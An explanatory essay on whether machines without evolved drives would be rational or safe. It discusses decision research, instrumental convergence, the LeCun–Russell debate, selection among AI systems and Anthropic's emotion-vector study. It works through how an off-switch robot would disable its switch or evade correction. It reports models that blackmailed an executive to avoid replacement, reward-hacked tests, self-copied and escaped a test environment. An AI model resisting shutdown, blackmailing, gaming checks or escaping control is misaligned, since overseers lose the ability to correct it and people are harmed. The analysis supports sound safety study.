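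In *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022) argue that the data support neither side. Healthy players chose deck B much more often than deck A, although both lose the same amount over ten cards. Chiu and colleagues conclude that players are shortsighted and like decks that win often. This explains the difference between A and B well, but it doesn't account for the whole game. Players didn't choose deck B much more often than the 25 times expected by chance, and both groups took about 60 of their 100 cards from the good decks.

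Most of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from this one game. The Psychologist reports that Rebecca Wright and Tim Rakow tested the hypothesis with a different task, in which people decide how far to pump up a balloon, and found little evidence that bodily reactions shape decisions.

Losing emotional reactions can also help. Bechara and colleagues acknowledge that their patients make better decisions than healthy people in some tasks. For example, if someone could bet 1 dollar on each of 20 coin tosses and receive 2.50 dollars for every win, he should take every bet, and fear after a few losses would only cost him money.

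These patients also had drives. They reacted to wins and losses, and they apparently still wanted to win. A later analysis that Bechara and colleagues cite found that the patients' choices depended on the most recent result instead of all the results so far. That habit would lose money with deck B, where nine of the first ten cards carry no loss. A computer program with no feelings could avoid it by keeping an average for each deck. After ten cards from each, its averages would be −25 dollars per card for A and B and +25 for C and D. Playing well requires using past results to make the present choice, and emotion may be one way humans do this.

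### Emotion as an interruption

Emotion may also help people decide which of their goals to pursue at a given moment. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) started from the fact that people have many needs but can attend to only a few things at once. In a safe environment, they could deal with their needs one after another, as when a man finishes his tax return, then eats, then sleeps. But some needs can't wait. If the man's kitchen catches fire while he is working on his tax return, he has to deal with the fire immediately.

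Simon argued that part of such a mind has to keep watching for urgent needs while the rest works, and has to be able to interrupt that work. He thought that much of what people call emotion is the operation of this interrupt system. Three kinds of event can set it off: a sudden change in the surroundings, such as a loud noise; a bodily need, such as hunger; and a thought or memory that causes anxiety. For hunger and thirst, he described a level that rises with the time since the person last ate or drank and interrupts other activity when it reaches a threshold. The level has to rise faster for needs where the body's stores are smaller, because those stores run out sooner.

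On this account, a man who leaves his tax return because he smells smoke is acting rationally, even though an evolved fear interrupted his plan, because the interruption serves his other goals, including staying alive. Simon also described how the system can fail when an intense alarm doesn't stop and keeps interrupting the person's response to it, as when someone is too frightened to find the door. Practice reduces the need for interruptions, so an experienced cyclist can hold a conversation that a beginner would keep breaking off to look at the road.

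The theory doesn't cover everything people call emotion. Simon thought it probably didn't explain the intense feeling some people have when they listen to music, and envy that lasts for years doesn't look much like an alarm either. But it fits fear, hunger and sudden anger fairly well, and these are among the drives people usually mean when they say a machine would be free of them. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) later developed a related theory in which emotions arise from conflicts among a person's many goals.

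### Errors from limited computation

Some human errors may come from sensible ways of saving time and effort. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply to people the standard that Russell and Subramanian proposed for computer programs. For a given decision, they look for the method of thinking h that has the highest value of

E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h]

where E means the expected value, u is the utility of the resulting decision, and the cost is the value of the time and attention the person could have spent on something else. People don't solve this equation themselves. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution and learning have already supplied them with fairly good methods, many of which are simple rules that produce predictable errors.

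One such error is anchoring, in which people's estimates stay too close to their first guess. Someone estimating Norway's population might start with 10 million, adjust downwards a few times and stop too soon. Each adjustment takes time, and if later ones improve the estimate less and less, stopping early can be the best use of time.

Another is probability matching. Suppose that on each turn one of two levers pays, the left lever 70 per cent of the time and the right lever 30 per cent. Always pulling the left lever wins 70 per cent of the time, but people tend to pull it on about 70 per cent of turns and the right one on the rest, which wins only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent. People would produce this pattern if they imagined a single turn before each choice and pulled the lever that paid in their imagination. Lieder and Griffiths report a calculation that imagining just one turn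 is best when acting takes no more than three times as long as imagining. They also report that people move towards always choosing the better option when more money is at stake, as the theory predicts.

The theory even covers some apparent failures of self-control. Lieder and Griffiths cite work that explains occasional lapses as a trade-off against the mental effort needed to prevent them. People also sometimes make the opposite error to impulsiveness, gathering more information than they should before making simple visual judgements.

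This approach risks explaining too much. If a model doesn't fit people's behaviour, researchers using Lieder and Griffiths' method revise their assumptions about which mental operations are available and how much time and effort they take. With enough revisions, almost any error could look like a good use of limited resources. The lever example has this weakness, because someone who remembered that the left lever was better would win more often without imagining anything. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how well people use their resources. In one line of research on planning, people achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time.

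Tversky and Kahneman doubted that the effort of thinking explained the details of their results. When they repeated the pair of gambles with real money, 60 per cent of people still chose the worse pair and only 6 per cent the better one. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because they divided the amounts by 50 and only one participant in ten played. The largest prize was 20 dollars, so adding up the probabilities may not have been worth the effort.

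Neither prospect theory nor limited computation explains these errors mainly through hunger or fear. Evolved drives plausibly explain why the smoker lights a cigarette and why the wages are spent on Friday. But the evidence doesn't show that human irrationality comes largely from such drives, since many well-established errors involve no obvious drive, and some drives help people choose well.

### What a mind without drives would still need

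A machine that counts warehouse stock at night without hunger, fear or boredom would still need something to check its battery and watch for smoke while it counts, and to stop the counting if necessary. It would also need a way to give up, or it could search the same shelves until morning for a missing box. Simon listed four grounds on which a mind can end a task: it has reached the goal, the result is good enough, it has used up the time allowed, or it has tried all its methods and failed. He called the last two impatience and discouragement, which are feelings in a person but could be implemented in a machine with a timer and a checklist.

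These substitutes could fail in familiar ways. If the smoke alarm is too sensitive, the machine will keep leaving its work for no reason, like a nervous person. If it isn't sensitive enough, the machine will keep counting boxes during a fire. An engineer might well choose a setting that suits a modern warehouse better than evolved fear would, but lacking evolved fear doesn't guarantee a machine a good setting.

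A mind without emotions also doesn't have to pursue a single goal. Most computer models of human thinking in the 1960s looked single-minded, but Simon attributed this largely to their makers, who had oversimplified the programs' criteria for choosing. Chess programs that he and his colleagues wrote already took into account the safety of their pieces, control of the centre and the opponent's freedom to move in selecting each move.

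The machine would have a reason to adopt temporary goals, though. Lieder and Griffiths point out that an agent with unlimited computing power would not need goals in the everyday sense, because it could compare every possible outcome of every action. A limited agent saves a great deal of work by choosing one result, such as finding the missing box, and planning backwards from it, since it can then ignore almost everything else. But it could also miss a reason to drop the goal, so it would need something else to monitor for such reasons.

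## Whether a machine that never evolved would have drives

Read literally, the argument's second premise is almost true by definition, since a machine that did not evolve can't have evolved drives. But people who rely on it usually want the stronger conclusion that such a machine wouldn't resist being switched off or try to gain power. This follows only if nothing except evolution can make an agent behave in these ways.

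### Intelligence without a survival instinct

Zador and LeCun made the best-known version of the argument in Scientific American. They think people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in human ancestors, often violent primates who used intelligence to gain social dominance. Intelligence by itself, they write, does not generate a drive for domination, "any more than horns do". It is only the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and use them in pursuit of a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. In animals it came from natural selection, which built instincts for survival and reproduction into even the simplest nervous systems. An AI has no such history, so its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it.

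Zador and LeCun draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear dominance hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. This is reasonable evidence that intelligence alone doesn't produce an urge to dominate. We can learn much less from it about self-preservation, because all these animals have a survival instinct and so can't show how an intelligent agent without one would behave.

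There is also a gap in the logic of the article's subtitle, which infers that AI has no survival instinct because it never needed to evolve. The AI researcher Alex Turner points out on his website, TurnTrout, that even if evolution always produces a survival instinct, something that didn't evolve could still have one. Similarly, rain makes a pavement wet, but so can someone washing a car. Turner does credit the article with a good question: if people choose the machine's objective, why would they choose one that rewards seeking power?

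The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins reached a similar conclusion from the structure of the brain. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argues that the neocortex, the outer layer he considers the organ of intelligence, learns a model of the world, while motives come from older parts of the brain beneath it. He compares the model to a map, which "has no motivations on its own". When a person is hungry, for example, the neocortex might find two routes to food, one along a river and one across a field where tigers live. The older brain reacts to the thought of tigers by ruling out the field. On this view, engineers who copied only the neocortex would get a machine without hunger or fear, and would have to add any motives deliberately.

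Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, accepts that intelligence and motivation are separate but doesn't find this reassuring. A model of the world alone is not much use to someone who wants a job done. Hawkins himself says that nobody would want to send robotic builders to Mars and find them lying around in the sunlight. So a useful machine needs a component in place of the older brain that approves some plans and rejects others. Byrnes calls this component the judge and asks what its programmers should put in it.

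If the judge were an intelligent planner, it would need a motive of its own, which would also have to be explained. If it is a simple program, it won't understand the plans it has to assess. Suppose the robots on Mars need an oxygen converter, the converter needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant that they don't have. The judge favours a Mars colony but doesn't understand what a lubricant is. For the robots to pursue the lubricant, the judge has to learn backwards from the colony, coming to favour the converter, then the gear, then the lubricant. Byrnes believes that the human brain has a mechanism like this. A machine that had one would come to want many things that nobody programmed it to want, because they led to something it already favoured.

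Byrnes sees two ways for this to go wrong. The programmers may give the judge a crude substitute for what they want, as when a company tells an AI chief executive only to raise the share price and it learns to hack the stock exchange. The machine may also learn values that differ from the judge's. Byrnes's example is Hawkins, whose book describes how the neocortex can thwart the old brain and recommends doing so. One reader suggested that the judge could be a neural network that has learned to recognise good plans and needs no motives. Byrnes agreed that this was possible, but wondered what examples anyone would use to train it.

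Byrnes doesn't claim that such a machine would certainly be dangerous, and his reply concerns a particular brain-like design. But he does answer Hawkins's main point. Leaving out the older brain removes hunger and fear, but the designers then have to replace them with something else, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

### Survival as a means to an end

Self-preservation could appear even if the designers filled that gap with a harmless goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced systems, whatever their goals, would tend to avoid damage, improve themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He thought they would also tend to clarify their goals until they acted as utility maximisers, and to protect those goals and their measure of success from interference.

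Staying in operation is an instrumental goal for a paperclip maximiser, and so is keeping its present goal, since it would make fewer paperclips if someone changed its goal to making staples. It would have no reason to tamper with its own paperclip counter, because that would raise the count without producing any paperclips. It would have reason to acquire more steel and electricity, which would let it make more paperclips.

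Russell illustrated self-protection with a robot that fetches coffee. In his example, a person might switch the robot off before it delivers the coffee, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person. Russell said that however small the chance of interference, the robot's best plan includes pressing the button, although it has "nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully".

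A milder version, in which the robot can disable its own off switch, makes the reasoning easier to check. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, there is a 0.05 chance that someone will switch it off on the way, and disabling the switch costs 0.01 in time and effort. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. If it disables the switch, it is certain to deliver the coffee and gets 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, so it disables the switch. In general, if p is the chance of a shutdown, V is the value of the task and c is the cost of disabling the switch, disabling is better whenever

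pV > c

If disabling the switch lowered the robot's utility by 0.01, the robot would leave the switch alone when the chance of a shutdown was below 1 per cent. Russell could say "however small" only because pressing his button didn't lower the robot's utility.

The calculation doesn't include survival. Suppose that whenever someone switches the robot off, a newer one takes over and delivers the coffee 97 per cent of the time. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.97 = 0.9985, which is more than 0.99, so the robot doesn't touch it. A competent replacement would not usually ease a person's fear of death. So Zador and LeCun are right that this robot has no survival instinct, but it would still sometimes protect itself, as Russell says.

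### Whether safeguards would be enough

Russell used the coffee robot example in a Facebook discussion in September 2019, below LeCun's link to the article. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means.

LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine were foolish enough to give it an objective with no safeguards. He said cars would be deadly without brakes, which is why people fit them. By these numbers, he is partly right. If the designers subtract 0.1 whenever the robot disables its switch, disabling it is worth 1 − 0.01 − 0.1 = 0.89. That is less than 0.95, so the robot leaves the switch alone.

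But this works only while the chance of a shutdown stays below 0.11, the total deducted for disabling the switch. Suppose the robot is about to knock over a child and someone runs to shut it down, raising the chance of a shutdown to 0.2. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 0.8, while disabling it is still worth 0.89, so the safeguard fails when somebody most wants to use the switch.

The designers could raise the penalty to 1. Disabling the switch would then be worth −0.01, and the robot would never do it for a single cup of coffee, even if it knew that someone was about to switch it off. LeCun also correctly pointed out that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee. If it disabled the switch afterwards, it would lose 0.01 and gain nothing.

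Both replies depend on the task being small and finite. Suppose instead that the robot values every cup it delivers over the next 100 mornings, and that each morning there is a 5 per cent chance that someone switches it off for good before it delivers the cup. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect to deliver 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 18.9 cups. If it disables the switch on the first morning, it delivers all 100 cups and incurs a penalty of only 0.01. The penalty would have to be more than 81 to stop it. A designer can set a penalty that high, but only if she knows roughly how much the robot values its future work.

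She also has to know what to penalise. If the penalty applies only to disabling the switch, the robot might lock the kitchen door, losing 0.02 and keeping 0.98. Richard Mallah, another participant, argued that there are too many such exceptions to write them all into the objective, and that commercial pressure will lead people to sell AI before it is safe enough. LeCun answered that designers can add new terms when problems appear, and that this should be easier with machines than with people, because an engineer can modify a machine's firmware, while laws and education influence human motives only from outside.

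That is an advantage, but the robot may have a reason to obstruct the engineer. In Byrnes's version of the story, the owner comes to tell the robot to fetch tea instead. The robot foresees that after hearing this it will never fetch the coffee, so it turns off its microphone. LeCun's example of a successful correction was Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought the example proved his point, since a capable company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. The example seems to support both men. The company made the mistake but could correct it, partly because the program that ranked posts wasn't trying to prevent the correction.

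Zador objected that attacking people would rarely be the best plan, because they might retaliate. That risk works much like a penalty. If there is a 10 per cent chance that people stop the robot even after it disables the switch, the value of disabling it falls to 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.89. Russell replied that he had only described a problem in which switching off the person was the best solution. His example shows that a machine can do harm without hatred or ambition, while Zador's objection concerns how often a real machine would be in that position. But the better a robot is at avoiding retaliation, the less the threat deters it. If the chance of being caught is only 1 per cent, disabling the switch is worth 0.98 and is again the better choice.

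LeCun's most interesting reply was that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones. Otherwise, he asked, why don't non-social animals such as orangutans try to dominate others? He is right that a means can't be worth more than the end it serves. In the original example, preventing a shutdown is worth 0.05 to the robot and the coffee is worth 1. But the robot doesn't have to choose between them. It compares 0.05 with the 0.01 it would lose by disabling the switch, and even a weak motive will win if nothing stronger opposes it. The orangutan example is also inconclusive. An animal that lives alone would gain little by dominating its neighbours, and LeCun himself mentions in his article that male orangutans sometimes fight over females.

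Russell wanted machines to be uncertain about their objectives and to avoid disturbing things whose value they didn't know, rather than to have a better list of penalties. Suppose the robot believes that people will reach for the switch only when delivering the coffee would do harm, with a value of −1, perhaps because the cup is for a patient who mustn't have caffeine. If it leaves the switch alone, it gets 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. If it disables the switch, it gets 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1 − 0.01 = 0.89. If the chance of a shutdown rises to 0.2, the values are 0.8 and 0.59, so the robot has a stronger reason to leave the switch alone, whereas the fixed penalty of 0.1 stopped working. The weak point is the robot's trust in people. If it came to believe that they usually switched it off by mistake, it would again have a reason to disable the switch.

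Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, thought the disagreement came down to whether people could make a machine's objective match what they value. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, while Russell might not be, because human survival was at stake. Zador agreed with much of this and said that the problem was important and unsolved. By then they were arguing about how reliable engineers would be, and nobody was really defending the claim that a machine is safe because it didn't evolve.

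Turner thinks the participants should have debated how probable it is that seeking power is the best strategy, given the objectives a machine might have, or that a machine would learn to seek it. He has since warned against treating the reward in training as the system's goal, and this applies to the coffee robot too. A robot rewarded for each cup might learn only a habit of carrying cups to people, which gives it no reason to think about its off switch. The calculations above describe an agent that plans ahead and has the coffee as its goal.

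LeCun also said in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because developers trained each system in advance and it then did its task without regard to any objective. This description no longer fits the most capable systems, which can work on a task for hours and choose their own intermediate steps.

### Whether competition amounts to natural selection

Another objection is that AI systems do evolve. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applied three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin to AI. Natural selection occurs if individuals differ, some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring tend to resemble their parents. None of these conditions requires DNA. There are many different AI systems, some do better than others, and developers copy features of successful ones into later systems.

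Hendrycks expects the result to resemble the animal world, where selfishness is common and altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as among relatives. He argues that companies and governments that hand more decisions to AI will beat rivals that don't, and that the agents that help them win will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking. If he is right, advanced AI would have evolved drives of its own, and the second premise would no longer apply to it.

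Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but dog breeding satisfies them too. Breeders often killed dogs that were aggressive towards people, or prevented them from reproducing, and many breeds became meek and obedient as a result. Boudry and Friederich think the crucial question is who controls reproduction. Hendrycks's definition of natural selection covers both evolution in the wild and selective breeding, but he bases his prediction of selfishness on evolution in the wild. So far, AI development is closer to breeding, because people decide which systems to develop, release and copy.

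A hypothetical example shows how much depends on this control. Suppose one AI system in 100 resists deletion, and its copies do too. In each round, the operators delete half of the ordinary systems but none of the resisters, then copy the survivors until there are 100 again. The ratio of resisters to ordinary systems doubles every round, so after ten rounds about 91 per cent are resisters. Now suppose developers test every system and remove 90 per cent of the resisters but only half of the others. The ratio then falls by four-fifths each round, and resistance soon disappears.

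In this example, the developers need to catch more than half of the resisters. If they caught only 30 per cent, then 70 per cent of the resisters would survive, compared with 50 per cent of the others, and resistance would spread even though everyone was trying to remove it.

Boudry and Friederich consider several reasons why developers might fail, including that an AI that understands how people are selecting it could hide its selfishness. They reply that the AI would already have to be selfish to do this, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair answer to a claim about origins, but it doesn't help the developer in the example, who already has one resister in 100 and needs to find it.

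Developers also don't fully understand the systems they build, but Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders knew nothing about genes for most of history and still produced tame animals. They admit that breeding sometimes went badly wrong, as when it produced poisonous potatoes. Commercial competition worries them less than it worries Hendrycks. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses than an aeroplane and can fail in many more ways, but they see no reason for this to favour selfishness.

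They also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". An army could select AI systems for being lethal, as some breeders have selected dogs for being vicious. Like Hendrycks, they expect that if AI systems began copying themselves without human control and competing for computing time and money, many generations of this would produce systems that resist being switched off.

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. According to an announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI could evolve faster than organisms because it can pass on improvements acquired during its lifetime and doesn't have to wait for useful mutations. Boudry responded in a letter to the journal and in the Quillette article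 *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He welcomed the distinction, which is close to his own, but thought the three scientists exaggerated how near the ecosystem scenario was.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, respond that even breeding can fail, because developers can test only how a complex system behaves and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 uses, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. They also cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that these abilities did not come from evolution, but worry that a system able to copy itself could leave the breeder's control.

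The two sides disagree less about the mechanism than about how close AI is to escaping human control, and neither has a good way to measure how close it is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, criticize the distinction between breeder and ecosystem for this reason, and want regulators to assess how capable each system is of evolving. The two sides already agree on one practical question, since Boudry also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

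The comparison with dogs doesn't address the coffee robot example. Boudry's *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* concludes that AI systems won't develop self-preservation instincts unless people let them evolve through blind selection. That may be true of instincts, but the robot disabled its switch without one. Boudry and Friederich explicitly set instrumental convergence aside, and Quillette dismisses it fairly quickly as resting on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

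Boudry has since explained his doubts more fully, arguing that the word "goal" covers two different things. In his view, an animal's goals are drives that persist across situations and come with a sense of self and a deep impulse to survive, while a program's are narrow targets that depend on the context. If nobody asks a language model anything, he says, it will sit idle forever.

The coffee robot would also sit idle until someone asked for coffee. It has a reason to disable the switch only between the request and the delivery, so it needs neither a sense of self nor a goal that lasts beyond the job. Boudry's distinction suggests that such behaviour should be limited to the task, which matters a good deal if tasks are short. One of his readers replied that agents now pursue goals over longer periods, and another pointed to the agents running on OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment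 in 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. That incident shows that a system can take harmful steps nobody requested while it works on a task. It isn't evidence of a lasting drive to survive, since an agent could take the same steps just to complete the task.

Boudry and his critics also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that it may emerge from training as well as from evolution, and that it would give AI systems leverage over people. Boudry replies that a deployed model gains nothing by deceiving anyone, because its success has no effect on its future copies. He seems to overlook that a model could pass a safety test by misleading the testers, and the company could then build its next model from it. In that case the deception would have affected what gets copied. Boudry also compares a model's deception to its declarations of undying love, which appear to come from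 a human motive but don't. If he is right, a machine that never evolved can at least learn from human writing to act as if it had human drives.

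## What language models take from human text and from training

To predict the next line of a jealous husband's letter in pretraining, a language model has to represent jealousy somehow, whether or not its developers wanted it to. So nobody makes a language model by starting from nothing and adding only the motives they want, though people who expect a machine without human drives often imagine this.

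But a model can represent a motive without having it, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone. The motives in the text cast doubt on the second premise only if they affect what the model does.

### Amodei's argument about personas

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei argues against two groups. One believes that a model trained to do what people ask can't become dangerous, because a dangerous impulse would have nowhere to come from. The other believes that training makes power-seeking inevitable. They argue that power helps with nearly all of the varied tasks a model is trained on, from writing apps to designing drugs, so the model will learn to seek power as a general strategy and keep doing so outside training.

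In Amodei's view, this story tacitly assumes that the model has "a single, coherent, narrow goal" and works out everything else as a means to it. He thinks a model instead inherits a vast range of human-like motives, or personas, from pretraining, and that post-training mostly selects among these rather than giving the model a new goal. Post-training can also teach the model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to derive its methods from the goal alone. For example, a machine that wanted only to get a tax return accepted might consider bribing the inspector, whereas a model that had taken on the character of a conscientious accountant would fill in the form because such accountants do.

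Amodei's best evidence is an experiment at Anthropic. Researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. It cheated, and then began to behave destructively in other ways. Amodei thinks the model concluded it was a "bad person" and acted accordingly. Anthropic solved the problem by telling the model to cheat whenever it could and explaining that this would help the developers understand their environments. If training turned whatever it rewarded into a goal, the new instruction should have made little difference, since cheating earned the reward either way. The result suggests that what a model learns from an action depends partly on what kind of character would do it. But Amodei describes the experiment only briefly. He also says the broader idea, that a model's behaviour comes from machinery for simulating characters, is a hypothesis that Anthropic's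 researchers are still working out how to test.

A model's persona could also make it dangerous. Pretraining includes many stories in which machines rebel, and Amodei worries that a model could learn from them how an AI is supposed to behave. He also suggests that power-seeking could itself be a persona, just as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything the mastermind is trying to achieve. Such a model would seek power for its own sake, a drive that Zador and LeCun thought a machine would lack because it had no evolutionary history.

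Amodei rejects the idea that a model must have one narrow goal, but he concedes to the pessimists that it may come to pursue some goals for a long time. He expects some of the strange behaviours that models develop to be coherent, focused and persistent, and he says that models' long-term coherence increases as they become more capable, because longer tasks require it.

### Whether he attacks a straw man

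Critics replied that the pessimists don't assume a single narrow goal. A machine with a hundred aims would have as much reason to seek power as a machine with one. Yudkowsky has said that people discuss a machine that wants only paperclips because it is easier to explain. Others added that Amodei was wrong to call narrow behaviour a hidden assumption, because the pessimists argue for it as a conclusion.

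The argument for that conclusion is that the value of pursuing a goal further can fall faster for some goals than for others. Suppose a machine divides its steel between paperclips and staples. It values x units of steel made into paperclips at 2√x, and y units made into staples at 10 ln(1 + y), where ln is the natural logarithm. With 100 units of steel, its best plan is to make about 61 into staples and 39 into paperclips. With a million units, it should make about 99 per cent into paperclips, because the value of an extra staple falls faster than the value of an extra paperclip. The machine has the same two goals in both cases, but with enough steel it appears to pursue almost only one.

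This depends on the formulas, because a machine that valued both products by the same square-root rule would divide its steel equally however much it had. The argument also assumes that the machine maximises a fixed sum and has enormous resources. So the critics are right that Amodei misdescribes what many pessimists believe, but their argument doesn't show that the systems people are building will maximise anything in this way. Some critics think present models seem psychologically complex only because they are limited, and that the complexity will disappear as they improve, but nobody can test that prediction on present models.

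### Impulses that training rewards

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect present methods to produce a machine with one tidy goal either. If Anyone Builds It explains that a squirrel could in principle hide nuts because it understood winter and wanted descendants, but that this would take a sophisticated brain. Evolution could much more easily produce a compulsion to hide nuts. Developers train models by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers in whatever direction improves its score. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent also favours whatever mechanism produces better behaviour soonest, even if the result is a drive that nobody intended.

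Training often reinforced language models for flattering users. Yudkowsky and Soares think this left the models with something like a basic impulse to flatter, which would make flattery a drive in the full sense. A model that wanted to help people would praise them when praise was useful and stop when it did harm, but models have continued to flatter people at risk of psychosis.

A model might flatter people because training gave it an isolated impulse to do so, or because it took on an ingratiating persona from human writing, so flattery alone doesn't show which explanation is right. One way to tell would be to look for other habits of ingratiating people, such as blaming a rival or changing their opinions to suit the company. A copied persona should include some of these habits, while an isolated impulse could appear without them. Both explanations could also be true, since training could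 strengthen a habit that the model first learned from human writing.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect training to reward tenacity. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of *If Anyone Builds It*, they say that an AI might cure Alzheimer's disease with a few simple drug discoveries, but they think curing ageing would require an AI that persists through setbacks and plans its own experiments. They therefore expect companies to make models more driven as they train them on harder problems. A model could be driven in this sense without feeling determined, just as the chess computer Deep Blue played chess without any passion for it.

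They argue that tenacity can be useful even when aimed at slightly the wrong thing. Early humans wanted hot meals and sharper axes for their own sake, and these desires helped them have descendants. Much later, humans invented birth control and could satisfy such desires without having children. Similarly, training could reinforce the dogged pursuit of goals that match the developers' wishes only until the machine becomes clever enough to have other options.

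Evolution made people tenacious by giving them many desires, so the human example doesn't support the idea of a single goal. A person who works for ten years on one invention still stops to eat. Amodei and his opponents agree that models will become more persistent, but disagree about what goals those models will have. Neither side's account of present training leads directly to a machine with one narrow goal.

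Yudkowsky and Soares do imagine such drives disappearing later. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a mind with 200 odd wants, including a taste for code that uses memory elegantly, which began as a useful instinct and remained after it stopped being useful. This mind combines all its wants into one score and pursues that score without needing pleasure or pain. An AI that started with a drive to explore might also replace it with a calculation of the value of new information. The second premise could then be false of today's models but closer to true of their successors. But a machine would have to be able to rewrite its own motives and want to do so, and one that valued exploring for its own sake might prefer to keep the drive.

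### Emotions inside a model

Some of the best evidence about borrowed motives comes from looking inside a model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". When a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations for its stories, subtracted the average across all the emotions, and removed some patterns that also appeared in neutral text. They called the result an emotion vector.

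The vectors responded to the meaning of a message as well as to emotional words. For instance, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller for back pain, changing only the dose from safe to dangerous changed how strongly several vectors were active. This shows only that the model represents emotions. To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers used steering, which means adding a small amount of a vector to the model's activations while it works, or subtracting it. A steering strength of 0.05 means that the added vector is 5 per cent of the typical size of the activations.

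Steering changed the model's stated preferences. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and gave each activity a rating, as chess federations do for players. Being trusted with something important was rated 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed the description of an activity raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points, while adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

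Steering also changed how often the model behaved harmfully. In one test, the model worked as a company's email assistant and learned that a new system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the change was having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed him in 22 per cent of attempts. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72 per cent, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it to zero. The researchers used an early version of the model because the final version recognised such tests too often to blackmail anyone.

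In another test, the researchers gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could admit this or find a trick that passed the tests without solving the problem, a form of reward hacking. It cheated about 5 per cent of the time when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.1, and about 70 per cent of the time when they added it at the same strength. One task was to add up long lists of numbers impossibly fast. The steered model noticed that the test lists all followed a regular pattern and used a formula that would give wrong answers for many other lists. Its written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation, so a developer who read only the text would have missed the cause.

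These effects suggest that emotion can support good judgment as well as spoil it. With a lot of added anger, the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its means of blackmail, much as an angry person might ruin his own plan. But subtracting the "nervous" vector made blackmail more common, and the model expressed fewer moral reservations. Removing something that works like fear made the model more dangerous, which should trouble anyone who hopes that a machine without fear would be safer.

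The vectors are probably not drives in the same sense as hunger, which grows between meals even if nobody mentions food. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in the activations of the assistant character. The vectors track whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, including the emotions of the user or a character in a story. For example, "desperate" became more active during a long programming session when the model noted how much of its text allowance it had used. The model may still keep track of an emotion by looking back at earlier text. The vectors seem to be copied human patterns that can act like drives while a situation lasts.

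Some evidence suggests that the pattern comes from pretraining. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the model's emotional responses before and after post-training. The correlation was 0.83 for neutral questions and 0.67 for difficult or emotionally charged messages, where 1 would mean that the responses rose and fell exactly together. Post-training strengthened gloomy and reflective emotions and weakened playful and spiteful ones. The model's preferences also stayed much the same, except that it became less willing to do harmful tasks. This is roughly what Amodei's account predicts, since post-training seems to have adjusted a character that was already there.

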